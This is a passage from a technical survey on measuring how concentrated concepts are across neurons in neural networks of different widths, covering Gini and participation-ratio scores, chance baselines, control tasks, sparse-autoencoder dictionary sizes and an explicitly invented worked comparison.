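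The uncertainty intervals also depend on what is resampled. Wilam generated the prompts for each Python element from eight structural templates, with 90 prompts per template in each of two sets. The two sets used the same templates with different variable names and surroundings, and their response profiles were nearly identical (median cosine similarity 0.986). But this agreement understated the uncertainty because it didn't include the effect of choosing other templates. Wilam therefore computed the intervals by resampling whole templates. Even these intervals were too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 of the 188 elements. For natural language, the equivalent is to resample whole documents instead of sentences, because sentences from the same document are not independent.

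### Gini scores over directions and frequencies

Several recent papers report Gini scores for transformers, but not all of these scores measure how few units a concept depends on. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) make the widest comparison across model sizes, studying 27 concepts, such as verb forms and pairs of languages, in 17 language models with residual streams of 896 to 5,120 coordinates. For each concept, they took the average difference between activations for pairs of words and measured how much of its squared length lay along each eigenvector of a matrix that describes how the model's output vectors for different tokens vary.

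An ordinary Gini index sorts the shares by size, but Acharya and colleagues sort the directions by variance, from high to low, and add up the concept's shares in that order. Their "Gini deviation" is the signed area between the resulting curve and a uniform baseline. It is negative when the concept lies mainly in low-variance directions. A concept entirely along the highest-variance direction is as concentrated as one entirely along the lowest-variance direction, so the two have the same ordinary Gini index, but their Gini deviations have opposite signs.

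The deviation was negative in all 17 models, averaging −0.28, although random directions in these models also score below zero. It had no consistent trend with size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it was −0.36 in the smallest model and −0.35 in the largest, and ranged from −0.27 to −0.40 in the three models between them. In Qwen 3, it became steadily more negative with size, from −0.22 to −0.36. The highest and lowest values, −0.08 and −0.44, come from two models with the same width, 2,048, so width can't account for the difference.

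These results suggest that concepts tend to avoid high-variance directions in both small and large models. They don't show whether concepts use more or fewer units in larger models, because the eigenvectors combine many residual stream coordinates. A concept could lie along a single eigenvector and still involve every coordinate, or lie along a single coordinate and involve every eigenvector.

The same distinction applies to small networks that do arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They converted its token embedding matrix into frequencies and tracked the Gini index and the reciprocal of a participation ratio over these during training. Both stayed low while the model was memorising the training examples and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as it began to solve new ones. The number of frequencies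 is the same throughout training, so it can't explain the rise.

Zhang and colleagues' participation ratio is harder to compare with others because it squares the amplitudes twice. The strength of each frequency is already a squared amplitude, and the formula squares these strengths again before it computes the effective number. For two frequencies with amplitudes of 2 and 1, the effective number is 1.8 with shares of the amplitudes, 1.5 with shares of the squared amplitudes and 1.1 with their formula.

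A network can be concentrated over frequencies but not over neurons. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, five equally strong frequencies out of 56 would give a Gini index of 0.91. If the 433 neurons tuned to these frequencies contributed equally, the index over all 512 neurons would be 0.15.

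## Subtracting what chance gives at each width

Even a layer that has learned nothing about French gets a concentration score for it. A probe with random weights on 128 units has an effective number of about 62, and one on 16,384 units has about 7,900. Each width therefore needs its own chance level, which is the score a layer of that width gets when the network has learned nothing about the concept. Researchers can calculate this level, or measure it with random labels, random sets of units or an untrained network. These baselines can give very different results because each removes something different.

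### The scores of a random direction

The simplest chance level comes from a probe whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. These draws make every direction equally likely, and a scale-invariant score depends only on direction. Physicists have calculated several scores for random directions because they describe a quantum state by a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. For squared shares, *Realistic many-body quantum systems vs full random matrices* (2016) gives a participation ratio of about *d*/3 and an entropy of about log(0.48*d*).

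The chance level is about *d*/3 for weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their squares average 1 and their fourth powers average 3, so the participation ratio, (Σ*w*ᵢ²)² / Σ*w*ᵢ⁴, is about *d*²/(3*d*), or *d*/3. The average sum of squared shares is exactly 3/(*d* + 2), according to *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025). The 3 in *d*/3 is the kurtosis of a normal distribution, and *Probing the randomness of ergodic states* (2020) points out that *d* divided by the participation ratio is the kurtosis of the list of weights. Random weights with heavier tails therefore have a lower chance level, such as *d*/6 for a kurtosis of 6.

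For normalised entropy, *Chaos and ergodicity across the energy spectrum of interacting bosons* (2020) gives the exact average,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*d*/2) − 2 + log 4) / log *d*.

In a wide layer, the numerator approaches log *d* − 2 + log 2 + 0.577, or log *d* − 0.73. *Exploring Hilbert-Space Fragmentation on a Superconducting Processor* (2024) derives this limit directly. Since e^−0.73 is 0.48, the effective number is 0.48*d*.

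The Gini index equals the average difference between two randomly chosen weights, divided by twice the average weight. Absolute values of standard normal draws average 0.80 and differ by 0.66 on average, so their Gini index is 0.41 (exactly √2 − 1). The largest 5% of the weights lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero and account for 28% of the total squared weight.

| Score of a random direction | *d* = 128 | *d* = 16,384 |
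|---|---|---|
| Effective number from entropy, squared shares | 62 | 7,900 |
| Participation ratio, squared shares | 43 | 5,460 |
| Normalised entropy, squared shares | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Gini index, absolute shares | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Top 5%, squared shares | 26% (top 6 units) | 28% |

The Gini index has the same chance level at both widths because the two lists of weights come from the same distribution. The chance levels of the effective numbers grow in proportion to the width. Normalised entropy falls short of 1 by about 0.73/log *d*, so it rises by 0.07 from the narrower layer to the wider one, although neither has learned anything. Chance levels also depend on the type of share. With absolute shares, those of the two effective numbers are 0.75*d* and 0.64*d*.

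Real probes can differ from these values. An L1 penalty sets most weights to zero even when the labels are random, and correlated units don't get independent weights. The formulas are useful as a quick check, but for a published comparison it's safer to train the same kind of probe on random labels at each width and compute the score from its weights.

### Choosing the best of many units

A wide layer has more units to choose from, so its best unit looks better. Only part of this advantage is real, and the rest is due to chance.

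Suppose no unit carries any information about French, and half of *n* training texts are French. Each unit's activation still correlates slightly with the label by accident, typically by about 1/√*n*. The largest of *d* such correlations is roughly

√(2 log *d* / *n*).

With 1,000 texts, this is 0.10 for 128 units and 0.14 for 16,384. A 1-sparse probe on the best-looking unit would classify about 54% of the training texts correctly in the narrow layer and 56% in the wide one. On held-out texts, both probes would get 50% right. Held-out accuracy therefore needs no correction for accidental correlations, as long as researchers don't use the held-out texts to make any other choice.

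Reporting the best layer, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is such a choice. If probes guessed at random on 1,000 held-out texts and their errors were independent, the best of Pythia 70M's six layers would average about 52% accuracy, and the best of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers about 53%. Choosing the layer on validation texts and measuring accuracy on separate test texts removes this bias. The larger model might still have a better layer because it has more of them. Choosing among six evenly spaced layers in both models corrects for that too.

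Part of the wide layer's advantage is real when units are partly informative. Suppose the gap between a unit's average activation on French texts and on other texts varies randomly across units, with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the noise. The best unit then has a gap of about 0.56 noise standard deviations in a layer of 128 units and 0.83 in a layer of 16,384. Because these gaps are real, the best unit classifies 61% of held-out texts correctly in the narrow layer and 66% in the wide one, even though the units of both layers come from the same distribution.

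Random connections are enough to produce partly informative units. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated networks of randomly connected neurons and found single cells that distinguished 8 Hz inputs from 16 Hz inputs. When the task changed to 10 Hz against 20 Hz, an average of 22% of the cells gained or lost the ability to distinguish the two inputs. A partly informative unit is thus weak evidence that a network has learned the concept. To remove the wide layer's advantage of having more such units, one can look for the best unit among 128 chosen at random from that layer, or compare each layer with an untrained one of the same width.

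### What each baseline removes

| Baseline | What subtracting it removes |
|---|---|
| Control labels, such as one random tag per word | What the probe can do by recognising words |
| Shuffled labels | What the probe gets from accidental correlations |
| Random sets of *k* units, real labels | What any *k* units would give, including copies |
| Untrained network, real labels | What the input and random connections give |

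**Control labels** need a separate measurement at every *k*, because a probe with more units can memorise more. In their study of four early language models, Durrani and colleagues computed selectivity with all units and again with the selected ones. Subtracting it from accuracy gives the probes' accuracy on random tags. These are the results for part-of-speech tagging:

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
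|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tags, all units | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Random tags, all units | 81.6% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Real tags, selected units | 95.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Random tags, selected units | 64.2% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 57.7% |

Reducing the number of units to about 400 hardly affected accuracy on the real tags but lowered accuracy on the random ones by 8 to 19 points. Someone who measured the control task only on the full network would subtract far too much at the start of the curve. Network size doesn't explain all the differences, since BERT and XLNet have the same number of units but differ by 9 points.

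Durrani and colleagues used the units they had selected for the real task with the control labels too. Selecting units again for the control labels is fairer when comparing widths, because the control probe then has as many units to choose from as the real one. Both accuracies are also worth plotting, since selectivity can fall as *k* grows even when accuracy on the real task keeps rising.

Subtracting accuracy on control labels corrects for more than the probe's ability to memorise, because that accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can recognise words from the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe got 74% of random tags right. Its accuracy dropped when the model had random weights, although a probe that was only memorising should do equally well with any model. If a wider layer represents words more clearly, this correction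 will therefore penalise it.

For a property of whole texts, such as their language, one random tag per word doesn't work, so the control labels must follow some other irrelevant regularity. With parliamentary proceedings, one could give every session a random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising the session. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* combines such a control with shuffling. It gives each position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, and it also shuffles the real labels among activation vectors from the same position. The control probes use the same data splits and penalties as the real ones. All 50 real probes did better than their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected more than the position.

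**Shuffled labels** give a held-out accuracy of 50% at every width if half the texts are French, so they add little to an accuracy curve except to reveal errors, such as the same text appearing in both training and test data. They are more useful for scores computed from weights, because those scores have no held-out version.

**Random sets of units** show how much the selection matters, but subtracting their accuracy can remove real information. In the running example, a random set of 128 units is 41 points less accurate than the best 128 after padding, but only 6 points less accurate after copying. The small difference in the copied layer reflects redundancy in how that layer stores French. Durrani and colleagues found a similar contrast when they kept 20% of BERT's units and set the others to zero. For part-of-speech tagging, the top-ranked units gave 90% accuracy and random ones 28%,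 but for supertagging the figures were 75% and 71%.

**Untrained networks** can be a demanding baseline. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo with an untrained recurrent network that read ELMo's trained word vectors:

| | Accuracy on real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The second layer has the highest selectivity of the three, though its accuracy is only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, a gain that by itself would suggest it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained network rely on recognising words, while those on the second layer rely on something the model has learned.

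The result depends on the task and on which parts of the model stay trained. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on untrained models did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, but far worse than probes on trained models. They were as accurate as probes on the untrained models' word vectors, so here too the untrained layers seem to offer little beyond the word's identity.

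### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles*, from November 2026, combines several of these baselines in one measurement. Wilam used three sets of prompts to measure how OpenCoder-1.5B responds to elements of Python. For the "for" loop, set A contains loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a string or comment, and set C is ordinary code. Each neuron's score is its average activation at the word "for" in set A minus the same average in set B. Subtracting the set B average removes what the word alone explains, as a control task would. Wilam measures activations relative to how much the neuron normally varies in set C, at the same kind of token and in the same fifth of the prompt. The scores of all the model's neurons form the element's profile.

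Each profile has two versions, because Wilam generated the prompts twice, as described earlier. If cos is the cosine similarity of the two versions, the noise unit is

√(2(1 − cos)),

which is the distance between them after scaling both to length 1. At the typical similarity of 0.986, it is 0.17. Wilam expresses the distance between any two profiles, such as those of one element at two stages of training, as a multiple of this unit.

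Before interpreting the profiles, Wilam checked that they were larger than chance would produce. For 31 elements, Wilam shuffled the A and B labels, and the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles' sizes was typically about an eleventh of the real profile's size. Comparing two halves of the same set gave an even smaller value. Even in a network with random weights, five percent of the neurons would respond most strongly to an element, so Wilam also ran the same prompts through untrained networks with OpenCoder's architecture.

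An element counts as concentrated if it meets two conditions, which Wilam fixed in advance. The share of the squared profile held by the top 5% of neurons must exceed the untrained network's share by more than three noise units. The similarity between the two versions of the profile must also be at least 0.20 higher than in the untrained network. The second condition guards against profiles that concentrate on different neurons each time.

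The "for" loop shows why the untrained network matters:

| | Untrained | 4 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 2,034 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share held by the top 5% | 0.390 | 0.471 | 0.538 | 0.505 |
| Similarity of the two profiles | 0.427 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

The top 5% already hold 39% in the untrained network, above the 28% of a random direction. The fully trained network's share is 23 points higher than a random direction's, but only half of that difference comes from training. Most elements are more concentrated than "for". The companion paper *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found that for 167 of the 169 elements suitable for analysis, the top 5% held at least half of the squared profile after only 0.2% of training.

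The choice of baseline matters just as much for overlap between sets of neurons. The top 5% of neurons from the two versions of a profile shared 28% of their members in the untrained network, compared with 84% in trained networks and 5% for random sets. The overlap between top sets in successive recordings was similar, at 27% and 29%, in untrained networks with different random weights, so this chance level seems fairly stable.

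Probes on single layers were 50% accurate with shuffled labels. With real labels on the untrained network, their median accuracy at telling set A from set B was 65% on the residual stream, which has 2,240 coordinates, and 80% on a layer's 6,144 neurons. Width may not be the reason for the gap, because the two medians cover different numbers of elements and the neurons are also nonlinear. On trained networks, accuracy was almost always near 100%, which is too high to use for ranking the elements.

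To check that the top neurons affect the model's predictions, Wilam switched them off for 16 elements whose grammar restricts the next token. At the end of training, this raised the prediction loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than switching off the same number of random neurons. However, which neurons were in the top 5% kept changing throughout training. Only 14% of those selected at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end, although the concentration of "for" had barely changed. Two networks can therefore be equally concentrated without having similar neurons.

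The main limit for comparing widths is that Wilam's distances apply only within one architecture. Both profiles must list the same neurons, and the noise unit can differ between models. Even within OpenCoder, changing the mix of prompts moved the typical profile by 2.3 noise units. The method still offers a way to compare models of different width, which is to measure each one against its own untrained network and compare how far the scores rise above chance. Wilam has not tested this on a second model.

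### Rescaling by chance

Chance levels can be put on a common scale with the formula

(score − chance) / (maximum − chance),

where the maximum is the score of the most concentrated result possible. The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 at the maximum, whatever the width. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses an equivalent formula for prediction errors. It trains probes on shuffled targets 10 times and computes one minus the real error divided by the average control error. If the maximum is perfect accuracy, this gives the same result as rescaling accuracy.

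For an effective number, the most concentrated result is 1, and for normalised entropy it is 0, so these take the place of the maximum. In the running example, with random directions as the baseline for the scores of the weights and 50% for accuracy, the rescaled values are:

| Rescaled score | Narrow layer | After padding | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 8 units | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
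| Gini index | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Participation ratio | 0.83 | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Rescaling can change which layers score as equally concentrated. Before rescaling, the participation ratio was 8 in both the narrow and the padded layer. After rescaling, it differs between the narrow and padded layers but is nearly the same in the narrow and copied layers. The ratio's chance level is proportional to the width, so subtracting that level and dividing by it turns a number of units into something close to a share of the layer. Accuracy with 8 units doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same at every width.

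No chance level can keep a score of the weights the same under both padding and copying. The padded and copied layers are equally wide, so the formula subtracts the same chance level from both scores and divides both by the same number. If the scores differ before rescaling, they still differ afterwards, and at most one can match the narrow layer's score. The formula corrects the zero point, but researchers still have to decide which kind of widening should leave the score unchanged.

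Rescaling also doesn't remove noise from a probe that has found some real units. The small random weights from the earlier example raise the padded layer's entropy-based effective number from 8 to 1,100 and lower its rescaled value from 0.999 to 0.86, so French still looks less concentrated.

The result also depends on the baseline. For the "for" loop at the end of training, the share held by the top 5% rescales to 0.31 if the baseline is a random direction and to 0.19 if it is the untrained network. The untrained network is the better baseline for measuring what training added, because it has the same architecture and runs on the same prompts.

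## Testing a score and carrying out a full comparison

The formulas so far predict how a score responds to padding, copying and spreading. A real measurement also depends on how researchers rank the units, how they train the probe and how many texts they have, so the result can differ from the prediction. Researchers can check for this by altering a layer in a known way and measuring again. If the score responds wrongly, it isn't ready for comparing two networks.

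### Padding, duplicating and planting

Appending idle units to the narrow layer tests how a score responds to padding. Appending zeros only checks the formula. It's more informative to append real activations from the wide layer, shuffled so that each text is paired with the activations for another. These units keep their usual distributions and correlations but carry no information about the text. In the running example, the 8 French units should still be sufficient after 16,256 such units are added. If the procedure now needs 12, it is selecting idle units by chance, and the remedy is to use more texts. For scores computed from weights, the same test shows how much the small random weights affect the result.

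Duplicating every unit tests the ranking method and the penalty. A greedy search should still need 8 units, while a ranking by mean difference may need hundreds. Exact copies are an easy case, so it helps to repeat the test with independent noise added to each copy.

Planting a concept in a layer tests the measurement against a known answer. One can give each text a random label of 0 or 1, pick 8 units at random, and raise their activations on the texts labelled 1. It's better to do this by adding a constant to each unit's input to the nonlinear function, because many ReLU units output exactly zero on most texts, and a constant added to the output would reveal the label. A probe restricted to the 8 planted units then measures how accurately they predict the label in that layer. The full procedure should find a set of about the same size and accuracy at both widths. Planting a weak signal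 in 1,024 units of the wide layer tests whether the procedure can also detect a concept spread across many units.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used synthetic data with known features to test the scores researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated the activations from 16,384 features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, too few for all the features, then added one perfect autoencoder built from the true features and three deliberately damaged autoencoders.

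For features the autoencoders had room to learn, accuracy with the best single latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the latents matched the true features. For features outside their capacity, the negative control, the correlation was 0.01. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder had above 99% accuracy on single features, although the match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy with a fixed number of latents, *k*, is therefore a poor score once *k* is large enough for nearly every layer to do well.

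### Training one architecture at several widths

The most direct test is to train one architecture at several widths on the same data, with the same depth and number of steps. This isolates the effect of width, unlike a comparison of published models such as the Pythia family.

Each width needs several training runs with different random seeds. Chanin trained four similar variants of one autoencoder with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven of the scores clearly distinguished the variants despite the variation between seeds and training checkpoints. On some of the others, including one version of accuracy with a single latent, a different variant scored best for each seed.

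A reasonable design would use widths of 512, 2,048 and 8,192, with three seeds at each width. If changing the seed typically changes the number of sufficient units by a factor of 1.25, the growth exponent estimated from these nine networks has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish a constant number of units from a constant share of the layer, though the trend might change beyond 8,192 units.

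### Matching widths by drawing units at random

When retraining isn't possible, one can compare the narrow layer with 128 units drawn at random from the wide layer. Both lists then have the same length, so width no longer affects the formulas, and the wide layer no longer has more units to choose from.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the wide layer uses its width. After copying, 1,024 of the 16,384 units carry information about French, so a draw of 128 units contains 8 of them on average. Some of these are copies of the same original, and a draw misses any given original about 37% of the time, so it covers about 5 of the 8 originals. The comparison is slightly unfavourable to the wide layer but still meaningful.

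After padding, only 8 units carry information about French. A random draw contains 0.06 of them on average, and about 94% of draws contain none. A researcher who relied on these draws would conclude that the wide layer hardly represents French, even though 8 of its units represent it just as well as the narrow layer's units do. Random draws measure how informative a typical unit is, so they are a poor control for questions about the best units. Widening the narrow layer with shuffled units, as in the padding test, is a better control for those questions because it equalises the widths without discarding any units.

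### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders are well suited to testing a score because researchers can train dictionaries (sets of latents) of many sizes on one layer. The network, the texts and the information about French stay the same, and only the number of units changes. The results show how a score behaves but don't show what networks do with extra width. Researchers choose the dictionary size, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against treating that size as a count of the network's features.

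Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a dictionary with more latents than there are concepts must contain either dead latents, which never activate meaningfully, or several latents for the same concept. These correspond to padding and copying. Published dictionaries show both, along with latents for new concepts:

- *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. In the larger one, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 resembled existing latents.
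- In *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image models, larger dictionaries split features into narrower ones and had a much higher share of dead latents.
- *Beyond SAEs* matched dictionaries 4 and 16 times as wide as the layer. With its own training method, about half of the reproducible latents in the smaller dictionary had at least two counterparts in the larger one. A latent for plants, for example, matched four narrower ones for topics such as crops and flowers. With standard ReLU autoencoders, the figure was 12–37%.

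Larger dictionaries are also more prone to absorption, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In absorption, a narrow latent takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. A latent for words beginning with S might fire on only 95% of them, and a 1-sparse probe using that latent would miss the rest.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B. They ran *k*-sparse probes, which use only a few latents, on 35 tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession. Accuracy hardly depended on dictionary size. With every dictionary, the probes did clearly better than probes on the same number of residual stream coordinates, which scored 0.65.

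Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested dictionaries of up to a million latents for one layer of Gemma-2-9B on 113 tasks. Averaged over tasks, values of *k* and levels of sparsity, smaller dictionaries did slightly better, but performance barely changed with size. Size may matter more for individual tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents and found that the relationship between size and performance was complex and depended on the dataset, both with one latent and with 50.

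The result from 113 tasks is the strongest of these. Chanin repeated the tests on a single autoencoder with different seeds and found that, with one latent, SAEBench's original five datasets can't reliably detect differences below 0.035, while the 113 datasets can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004.

If about the same small number of latents is enough to reach a given accuracy at every size, the share of latents needed falls as the total grows. From 16,000 latents to a million, it falls about 64-fold. Someone who reported only shares would conclude that concepts had become far more concentrated, although the network had not changed.

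Counting every relevant latent gives a different result from probing. *How does My Model Fail?* (2025) trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, and found 170 latents relevant to physical plausibility in a dictionary of 1,024 and 1,896 in one of 16,384. The number of relevant latents rose 11-fold as the dictionary grew 16-fold, a growth exponent of 0.87, so their share fell by about a third. Physical plausibility is a broad topic, so many of these latents probably stand for different concepts. Still, the contrast with the probing results would be expected if larger dictionaries add related latents without making the best ones much less accurate.

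The choice between a fixed number and a fixed share of latents also affects experiments that switch latents off. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on biased data, such as a set in which all professors were men and all nurses were women. They then switched off the 20 latents most related to gender and measured how much this corrected the probe. For most kinds of autoencoder, the correction was weaker with larger dictionaries.

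One possible reason for the decline is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this, because the decline persisted across budgets from 5 to 500 latents. But at each budget they used the same number of latents from each dictionary, rather than the same share. The score itself may also be flawed, since Chanin's perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

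### A worked comparison

The figures in this comparison are invented. A small language model has MLP layers of 512 units, and a large one has MLP layers of 16,384. Researchers want to know whether French is equally concentrated in both. They run both models on the same texts and use validation data to choose one layer in each. They rank the units by mean difference, retrain the probe at each *k* and measure accuracy on separate texts. The best probe of any size reaches 95% accuracy in both layers.

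The comparison is much easier when the layers have equal full accuracy, but they may not. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports higher probing accuracy on Gemma-2-2B than on the much smaller GPT-2 Small, and attributes the difference to model scale.

To reach 90% accuracy, a probe needs 6 units in the small model and 40 in the large one. That is 6.7 times as many units, but the share of the layer falls from 1.17% to 0.24%, so French is less concentrated in the large model by number and more concentrated by share. The growth exponent is 0.55. Resampling the texts gives 5 to 7 units in the small model and 33 to 49 in the large one. Combining the extremes of these ranges gives exponents from 0.45 to 0.66, so neither the number nor the share stayed constant.

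At least three arrangements of the wide layer could produce the figure of 40. In all of them, the small model has 9 equally informative units with independent noise.

- **Independent units:** The same total signal is divided among 65 weaker units with independent noise.
- **Correlated units:** Each of the 9 units has become a group of 32, and the noise within a group has a correlation of just over 0.2.
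- **Near-copies:** Each of the 9 units has become 32 almost identical ones. Only about 6 units are really needed, but the ranking by mean difference keeps selecting copies of units it already has.

Further measurements distinguish them:

| | Small model | Large model, independent units | Large model, correlated units | Large model, near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying units | 9 | 65 | 288 | 288 |
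| Carrying units as a share of the layer | 1.8% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gap between French and other texts in each unit, in standard deviations | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Units needed for 75%, greedy search | 2 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Units needed for 90%, greedy search | 6 | 40 | 40 | 6 |
| Units needed for 93%, greedy search | 8 | 53 | 86 | 8 |
| Fewest removals that bring accuracy below 90% | 4 | 26 | 126 | 128 |
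| Clusters at a strict correlation threshold | 9 | 65 | 288 | 9 |

A greedy search reveals near-copies because the number of units needed drops from 40 back to 6, and the correlation clusters confirm this. Neither test distinguishes independent units from correlated ones, since both arrangements need 40 units for 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.2 is too weak to form clusters. The removal curve does distinguish them, with 26 removals against 126, and so does the accuracy curve at other thresholds. The growth exponent is between 0.49 and 0.55 at all three accuracies with independent units, but rises from 0.36 to 0.69 with correlated units.

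These arrangements support different conclusions. If the units are independent, French is spread over more units in the large model, but those units make up a smaller share of the layer. If they are correlated, the same share of both layers carries French, and a probe needs more units in the large model because each one gives a weaker signal. If they are near-copies, French can be read from a few units as easily as in the small model, and the large model's extra units are redundant. The extra units could also respond to different kinds of French text. Labelling each kind separately would show whether they do.

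The chance level can also affect the figures. Karvonen and colleagues found that a probe on the residual stream of Pythia 1B was 94% accurate, but a probe on the same model with random weights reached 84%. Passing a threshold of 80% would therefore not have shown that the model had learned anything.

Suppose that in untrained versions of the two invented models, the best 6 units of the narrow layer reach 62% accuracy and the best 40 of the wide layer reach 71%. An accuracy of 90% is then 74% of the way from the untrained accuracy to 100% in the small model, but only 66% of the way in the large one. To get equally far, the large model needs about 92% accuracy, which takes 50 units if they are independent and about 70 if they are correlated. This raises the growth exponent from 0.55 to 0.6 or 0.7, respectively. The number of units still grows with width and their share of the layer still falls,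 but the share falls less than it first seemed to.

### What to report and what to check

A reader can judge a comparison, and convert it to another score, if the report includes:

- the width and position of each layer, the number of layers in each model, and what counts as a unit
- the whole accuracy-versus-*k* curve for both layers, with the full accuracy and the chance level at each width
- the number of units and the share side by side, at two or more accuracies
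- the ranking method, the scaling of the activations, the type and strength of the penalty, and the number of texts
- for scores computed from weights, whether the shares are absolute or squared
- the number of removals needed and the correlations between informative units
- an interval for the difference between the models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which compares two dictionaries, computes it from paired differences over four datasets and three seeds, so that variation common to both dictionaries cancels.

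Reviewers should look for these errors:

- The authors selected units, layers or penalties on the same texts that they used to measure accuracy.
- They used one penalty strength at both widths, or L1 in one model and L2 in the other.
- They compared Gini indices or normalised entropies across widths without saying which kind of widening should leave the score unchanged.
- They divided by the size of the whole network in one place and by the width of a layer in another.
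- They drew random units to equalise the widths and took the resulting drop in accuracy as evidence of spreading.
- They attributed a difference to width although the models also differ in depth, training data or how well they represent the concept.
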